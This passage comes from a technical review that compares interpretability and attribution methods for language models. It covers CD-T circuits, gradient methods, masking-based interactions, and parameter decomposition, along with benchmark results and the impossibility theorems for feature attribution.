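Hsu and colleagues tested the first version of CD-T, which does not decompose the attention weights, on a more practical task. They collected 2,907 pathology reports from patients whose prostates had been removed because of cancer, and trained BERT to predict the primary Gleason score, which grades the most common pattern of cancer cells in the tissue. The model was 85.8% accurate. The reports average 471 tokens and are much less uniform in wording than IOI sentences.

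This version ranks heads by the average absolute value of β at the targets, without dividing by γ, and adds six heads at each level. The researchers chose six because it gave more stable circuits than one or three. They built a separate circuit for each of 20 random reports and kept the heads that appeared most often at each level. The resulting circuit has 30 heads at particular positions.

They compared it with a circuit from path patching, which tests the effect of one component on another along a chosen route:

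| Method | Nodes in the circuit | Faithfulness | Time for one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 30 | 46.0% | 1 h 52 min |
| Path patching | 18 | 41.9% | 3 h 37 min |
| Random | 30 | 1.26% | – |
| Random | 18 | 1.08% | – |

CD-T is nearly twice as fast because it needs one pass per head where path patching needs two. The difference in faithfulness is harder to interpret because the CD-T circuit is two thirds larger. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit for the true class divided by the full model's. Unlike the ratio defined earlier, it does not subtract the score of an ablated model. A logit of zero has no special meaning, so a faithfulness of 46% does not mean that the circuit makes 46% of the model's correct predictions.

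To see what the heads respond to, Hsu and colleagues collected the words that received unusually high attention at each level and grouped those with similar meanings. Heads in layers 10 and 11 attended mostly to words such as "grade" and "pattern" and to the symbols in expressions like "3 + 4 = 7". The digits of the score became prominent only in layers 7 to 9. Earlier heads may pick up the digits, and later ones may gather the result from nearby tokens. The researchers did not test this, for example by changing a digit and following its effect through the circuit.

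The 20 separate circuits usually differed by only one or two heads at some levels. This suggests that BERT processes these reports similarly, though a sample of 20 could easily miss a mechanism that few reports trigger. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that most methods assume a single mechanism for a whole task and never check whether the model handles all examples alike. CD-T is suited to such a check because it can score a single prompt.

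### Newer ways to test and find circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025 by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. It separately measures how well a circuit performs the task and how closely it matches the full model, which a single score would combine. EAP-IG was among the strongest methods in the published comparison. That comparison did not include CD-T, and Hsu and colleagues did not include EAP-IG in theirs, so neither shows how CD-T compares with the stronger gradient method.

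Relevance patching, which Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The two are the same for a plain ReLU, so the change would not fix the earlier example where EAP estimates no effect. They differ at smooth activation functions and at layer normalisation, where relevance propagation treats the scale as a constant and the gradient does not.

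*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Spectral Circuit Analysis, which searches for circuits without corrupted prompts. The method takes 100 examples of a task, with five paraphrases each, and computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. It averages the gradients over paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording. Within each layer, it then finds the main directions that the gradients of different examples share and ranks heads by how much they contribute to those directions.

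On GPT-2 small, this ranking performs about as well as EAP and EAP-IG. For IOI, its top ten heads all belong to the 26-head manual circuit, as do EAP-IG's. The evaluation still relies on clean and corrupted pairs. Zhang and colleagues do not run CD-T. They cite it as another method that works without constructing contrasts, although it needs special datasets to compute mean activations.

They also compared circuits across twelve tasks. Nine components, mostly attention heads in the first three layers, improved the score on every task when the model could use only the directions associated with them. Such general-purpose heads are a problem for any circuit method because a head can be necessary for a task without doing anything specific to it.

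Unpack, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), has the same problem. It holds the attention weights and MLP activations at their actual values so it can divide each component's input among the earlier components that wrote it. It passes credit backwards from the logit and, at each attention head, splits it equally among the query, key and value routes. A single run gives scores for input tokens, components and the routes between components.

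The separate routes provide detail that CD-T's head scores lack. In the manual IOI circuit, the heads that suppress the repeated name influence the name movers' queries. Unpack ranked these heads first among the query inputs, where they appeared in every case, but on the key route their median rank was 10 and they appeared in 48% of cases. The scores for how strongly one component feeds others also predicted the damage from cutting those connections, with rank correlations within layers of 0.72 to 0.96 for models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

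But Unpack also gave high credit to components in the first layer on every prompt, even when no name was repeated and there was no IOI task to perform. Chen, Plaat and van Stein interpret this as a constant contribution, like a bias. CD-T's starting split helps because a head that contributes the same vector to the IOI sentences and the comparison sentences has zero deviation from the mean, and therefore zero relevance.

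Unpack has its own safeguard against cancellation, but it can lose some of the credit being distributed. If two contributions are 3 and −2, their sum is 1, and dividing by it would give the first a share of 3. Unpack never divides by less than 80% of the sum of their absolute values, which is 4 here, so the shares become 0.75 and −0.5. They add up to 0.25, so three quarters of the credit is lost at that step. CD-T has a similar drawback because it merges β and γ where their signs differ. Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested Unpack's token scores against three other attribution methods, but not against CD-T.

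Other researchers question whether attention heads are the right units. Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues described in 2025, use features from a second network trained to approximate the MLPs. Each feature is active on relatively few inputs, and the graph traces how features contribute to each other and to the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that the second network computes differently from the original, which makes it hard to relate its features to the original network's weights.

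They decompose the weights instead. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple matrices, and a trained function estimates which of them a given input needs. If $g_c$ is the estimated importance of part $c$, the reconstructed matrix is

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors that define the part and $m_c$ is the fraction of it that stays. A part with importance 1 has to stay in full, while the method may reduce a part with importance 0 by any amount. Training requires the output to remain almost the same under every such combination, and an optimizer searches for combinations that break it.

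This is a much stricter test than the faithfulness ratio, which removes everything outside a circuit at once. It would detect the two omitted heads that add and subtract 2, because the optimizer could remove just one of them. Working on weights also avoids the choice between zero and mean activations. In attention layers, the resulting parts typically span several heads, which suggests that a circuit made of whole heads can split one computation or merge several.

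So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which is smaller than GPT-2 small. They compare it with methods that learn substitute features, not with CD-T. The decomposition also does not fully pass their own test, which searches for a harmful combination. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, since an optimizer can also exploit small amounts of random interference between unused parts. They do not yet know how much robustness is enough.

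## How reliable the scores are, compared with gradients and circuits

An attribution score can be called reliable for at least four different reasons:

- Its parts sum to the model's output.
- It predicts what happens when someone changes the input or a component.
- It recovers a rule that researchers know the model follows.
- It helps a person make a correct decision.

Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. Contextual decomposition always has the first by construction, whether or not it divides the credit correctly. Researchers have tested the main kinds of method unevenly:

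| | Parts sum to the output | Predicts an intervention | Recovers a known rule | Helps people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | Always, for a group and the rest | Word removal | Arithmetic in tiny LSTMs | Small studies, mixed results |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients only | Word and pixel removal, small changes to one feature | Arithmetic, formal languages, choice of document | Small studies, mixed results |
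| Masking-based interactions | Depends on the index | New masks, removed inputs, edited prompts | Artificial functions, formal languages | Guessing predictions from HEDGE phrases |
| Circuits | Not required | Ablation of everything outside the circuit | Agreement with manual circuits | Not tested for CD-T |

The entry for circuits in the third column is weaker than the others because a circuit identified by hand may contain mistakes. The designer of an arithmetic task or a formal language knows the right answer.

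### One function, five answers

The ReLU example from the decomposition rules shows how one of these properties can hold without another. Let $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, with inputs 2 and −3 and a baseline of zero. Tsang and colleagues use this function as a basic example of an interaction, because it isn't the sum of a function of $x_1$ and a function of $x_2$. The output is 2 when only $x_1$ is present and 0 in the other three cases.

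| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | Does a tiny change in this input change the output? |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | How much does this input add while both grow together from zero? |
| Occlusion | 0 | −2 | How much does this input add when the other is already present? |
| Averaged decomposition | 1 | −1 | How much does this input add on average, over both orders? |
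| ReLU rule, each input chosen in turn | 2 | 0 | What would the unit output if it received only this input? |

The gradient is zero because the inputs sum to −1, so the unit is off. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because the sum is negative all along the path from the baseline.

All five answers are correct, but each misleads a user who is asking a different question. If the user deletes $x_2$, the output rises from 0 to 2, and only occlusion predicts this change exactly. If the user deletes $x_1$, the output stays at 0, although the ReLU rule gave $x_1$ a score of 2. If the user instead raises $x_1$ to 4, the output becomes 1, although three of the methods gave $x_1$ a score of zero.

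Scores with the correct sum also aren't necessarily the most useful. The output is the same at the input and at the baseline, so scores that account for the change should sum to zero. The scores from both gradient methods do, but they don't show that $x_2$ is keeping the unit off. Occlusion shows this, although its scores sum to −2.

In a deep network, occlusion is still an experiment that anyone can run. The ReLU rule loses its simple meaning there because of how contextual decomposition divides biases, so researchers have to test whether β predicts the effect of any change.

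### Adding and subtracting two numbers

The most direct test of contextual decomposition against known answers is a 2019 arithmetic task by Arras and colleagues. They gave LSTMs sequences containing two numbers to combine and several to ignore. They trained 50 networks to add and 50 to subtract, each with a single hidden unit, and all of them learned the task almost perfectly.

For subtraction, a good score for the first number should rise with that number, and a good score for the second should fall. The ideal correlations are therefore 100% and −100%, and the two numbers should receive all the credit:

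| Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Relevance propagation, no credit to gates | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |

All four methods had correlations above 99.9% on addition. An LSTM can add without tracking the order of the numbers, but to subtract, it must use its gates to track which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails on subtraction because the gates saturate, which makes the method's way of splitting them inaccurate. Occlusion may fail because the networks were never trained on a sequence with only one relevant number.

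This is a serious result for a method designed around LSTM gates, but it comes from networks with one hidden unit. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) repeats the tests and warns that passing the subtraction task does not make a method suitable for every complex prediction. The relevance propagation rule that passed also did worse on LSTMs with more memory cells.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Gradient times input passes the test on subtraction, but it was much worse than contextual decomposition at finding words whose removal hurts a sentiment classifier's performance.

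### Formal languages

Arithmetic tasks test scores for single inputs. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) tests interaction scores, using small LSTMs trained on artificial languages. The networks had to separate well-formed strings from strings with one altered symbol, and they reached 100% accuracy on training and test data. Since no shortcut solves the whole task, the networks must have learned the rules.

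In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random, so the only interaction that matters is between those two. In the other, called Dyck-2, round and square brackets must nest correctly, so each bracket should interact most with its partner. The score is the average relative rank of the correct pair, which is 1 if that pair always comes first and about 0.5 for random rankings.

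They tried seven methods. Group ablation replaces two symbols at once and records the change in output. The others were Archipelago, the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices, integrated Hessians, and two simpler measures based on second derivatives. The table shows five of them on the bracket language, with different replacements for missing symbols:

| Method | Zeros | The other bracket type | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings | Strings that fit the remaining symbols |
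|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.956 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | 0.554 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.895 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | 0.665 | – |

The baseline matters as much as the method. The Shapley interaction index is barely better than chance when the baseline is zeros, but perfect when the baseline is the other bracket type.

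For example, suppose the network outputs 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise, and the input is `()[]`. Swapping the type of both round brackets gives `[][]`, which is still well-formed, but swapping only one breaks the string. The interaction between the two is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For the two opening brackets, swapping both gives `[)(]`, which is not well-formed, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A vector of zeros is not a bracket of either type, and the network was never trained to respond to it.

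In the same example, the printed formula for group ablation would give the matching pair a score of 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. Group ablation's perfect result suggests that the ranking used the opposite sign.

Swapping bracket types works because it relies on knowing the rule, and English has no equivalent swap. Drawing replacements that fit the remaining symbols is more general and works almost as well. One can list all such replacements for a small artificial language, but for English one would need a language model to generate them, as sampling and occlusion (SOC) does.

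On the language with two identical symbols, Archipelago scored 1.00 with replacements from corrupted strings and 0.24 with replacements from well-formed ones. Integrated Hessians scored 0.31 with replacements from corrupted strings and 1.00 with well-formed ones. A plain second derivative, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93 on the same language but only 0.413 on brackets.

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa, a BERT-type model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each token interacted most with its grammatical parent. Here a baseline of zeros was among the best, scoring 0.746 and 0.741 with the two Shapley indices. Group ablation scored 0.757 with a padding token but only 0.491, about chance, with replacements sampled from books.

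The set-up that worked best on the formal languages would therefore have been a poor guide for English. But nobody knows how much RoBERTa relies on grammatical links, so a low score could also mean that the method is right and the model uses other cues. Jumelet and Zuidema call the difficulty of applying results from small tasks to large models the "Attribution Generalisation problem".

The study left out contextual decomposition because, it says, the method's extensions allow only neighbouring words to interact. That is true of the tree searches, but the decomposition rules accept any set of words, and Saphra and Lopez applied them to pairs of words that were not adjacent. Testing the method on the study's languages would show whether it finds interactions that are known to exist. Contextual decomposition has no explicit baseline, but its rules for convolutional networks start β from an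 input with everything outside the chosen set at zero. A zero baseline worked worst for most methods on the bracket language.

Baniecki and colleagues give an example from a small transformer trained to add integers. A minus sign should have no effect until a number follows it, but integrated Hessians assigns the sign an effect of its own. Their meta-attributions based on Shapley values correctly assign the effect to the sign and the number together. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

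### Subjects and verbs in transformers

For larger language models, researchers usually have to assume which evidence the model uses. In their 2025 comparison, Arras and colleagues explained why a model preferred the singular or plural form of a verb in 29,000 natural sentences. They used only sentences the model got right, and counted an explanation as correct if the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

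ALTI-Logit, one of the methods in the comparison, traces the logit back through the attention heads but not the multi-layer perceptrons. "Gradient size" ignores the gradient's sign.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient size | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
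| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP is best on Llama, and ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2. The same was true of a larger model from each family, and Arras and colleagues cannot explain the difference. So a good result on one transformer is weak evidence about another. Gradient times input, which passed the subtraction test, is no better than random on GPT-2 small.

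The answer key can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark always treated the first subject in a sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to a different verb. On a related ranking measure, ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 with that key to 0.81 with the corrected one.

A deeper problem is that the model may not choose a verb form based on the subject alone. If it predicts singular verbs by default, as Jumelet and colleagues' LSTM did, an accurate explanation might give the subject a low score, and this test would count that as an error.

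The comparison does not include contextual decomposition, and the results for relevance propagation do not apply to that method because the two divide biases differently.

### Which document the model used

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) create conflicts between a text and the model's memory instead of relying on grammar. For example, a model normally answers that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, so they give it a passage that places the club in Ankara. If it now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. When they add a second passage that names Calgary, the answer shows which of the two passages it used.

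Sun and colleagues tested integrated gradients, attention weights, masking one token at a time, and their own method, MechLight, on five language models and four data sets. MechLight computes token scores from findings about a model's internals, such as which attention head matters most for using the supplied text.

MechLight did best in all the scenarios, but the team that adapted it ran the comparison, so the result needs independent confirmation. Integrated gradients and attention weights did poorly in most scenarios. All methods became less accurate as the text grew longer, and all were biased by position when there were two passages. Masking and integrated gradients were biased towards the passage nearer the question, while attention weights and MechLight were biased towards the earlier one.

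The position bias matters in practice because it would send someone checking a source to the wrong document. The test shows which passage supplied the answer, but not how the model combined the words in that passage, so it cannot verify interaction scores.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these failures are unavoidable when scores are complete and linear. Scores are complete if they sum to the change from the baseline output, and linear if they treat each input separately when the model is a sum of one-input functions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

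The theorem concerns questions about a model's behaviour near the actual input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the predicted chance of a loan. It states that for any test based on a complete and linear score,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the test's guaranteed rate of correct answers for models that have the behaviour in question, and specificity is the same rate for models that do not. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no test based on these scores can guarantee a better combination. The result requires a model class that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do.

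Three functions of one input show the idea. The input is 2 and the baseline is 0:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Complete score | Output at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12\text{ReLU}(x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 − 0 = 1 for all three functions, even though a small increase in the input raises the output of one, leaves another unchanged and lowers the third. Linearity extends the problem to models with more inputs, because adding one-input functions of the other inputs doesn't change this score.

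The guarantee covers the worst case, so a method could still work well on typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of curves, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and changed features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying the direction of the effect and whether the feature mattered. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to random. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about scores for whole regions.

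The theorem does not apply to gradients for sufficiently small changes, because questions about such changes are questions about the slope, which gradients measure. For larger changes, gradients are not guaranteed to be reliable.

As stated, the theorem does not cover contextual decomposition with the proportional bias rule, whose scores are neither complete nor linear. But this method cannot tell the three functions above apart either. Every unit in them receives only $x$, so the convolutional rules assign all of each unit's bias to β, and the group score is 1 for all three functions.

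Bilodeau and colleagues extend their result to changes in groups of features, so scoring a group instead of a pixel does not by itself remove the problem. Groups do help with a different limitation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions of correlated features, and gives a positive result for grouped scores. This supports scoring phrases and regions, but does not show that β is the right score for them.

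*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, a ranking from one training run may not describe the next, because equally accurate networks can rely on different features. Suppose one network uses the patch beside a lesion and another uses the patch's shadow. A ranking must then differ between the networks, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two features unranked. The argument applies to any score used to rank features, including β, but it is not an objection to explaining one particular network.

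Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For the skin lesions, that would mean adding patches to photographs, although an attribution could still help identify the patch as something to test.

### Which method for which question

Much of the evidence for decomposition in large models comes from DePass instead of contextual decomposition. Hong and colleagues gave models false information before a question, used DePass to find the tokens that most activated an internal signal of untruthfulness, and masked them. For Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on one data set was 72.2% without the false information and 9.5% with it. Masking raised it to 55.6%, compared with 33.3% for an earlier method called TACS. This is a useful intervention test, but on a second data set TACS did better with both Qwen2 models, scoring 60.1% against 51.9% with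 the smaller one.

The table compares the main uses. The model sizes refer to published experiments already described, and larger models may be feasible:

| | Input decomposition | Gradients | Masking-based interactions | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How much of the output do the rules credit to this group? | How does the output respond to small changes, or along a path from a baseline? | Which inputs change the output only in combination? | Which components produce the behaviour on a task? |
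| Access needed | Weights, activations and a rule for every layer | Weights and derivatives | Numerical outputs | Weights and the ability to replace activations |
| Cost | About one run per group; DePass scores all parts in one pass | One forward and one backward pass; 20 to 300 gradients for integrated gradients | Thousands of runs for ProxySPEX, tens of thousands for SPEX | One pass per head and prompt for CD-T; two runs and a backward pass for EAP |
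| Largest models tested | BERT for contextual decomposition, Llama-3.1-70B for DePass | Llama-2-13B | GPT-4o mini (size undisclosed) | GPT-2 small for CD-T, 6.9 billion parameters for Unpack |
| Best evidence | Removing high-scoring words lowers accuracy almost as much as with occlusion | Exact for small enough changes | Predicts outputs for new masks; edits to prompts changed the answers | Performance survives ablation of everything outside the circuit |
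| Main failure | Scores depend on conventions, and the subtraction test fails | Misses effects where the function is flat | Results change with the baseline | Average scores can hide errors on individual examples |

These kinds of methods can also be combined. MechLight uses knowledge of attention heads to highlight input tokens. In the other direction, Arras and colleagues suggest in their 2025 comparison that relevance propagation could find important components better than gradients do, because it usually found the right tokens more often. This is reasonable, but a method that scores tokens well may not do the same for components, and only interventions on the components can test the hypothesis.
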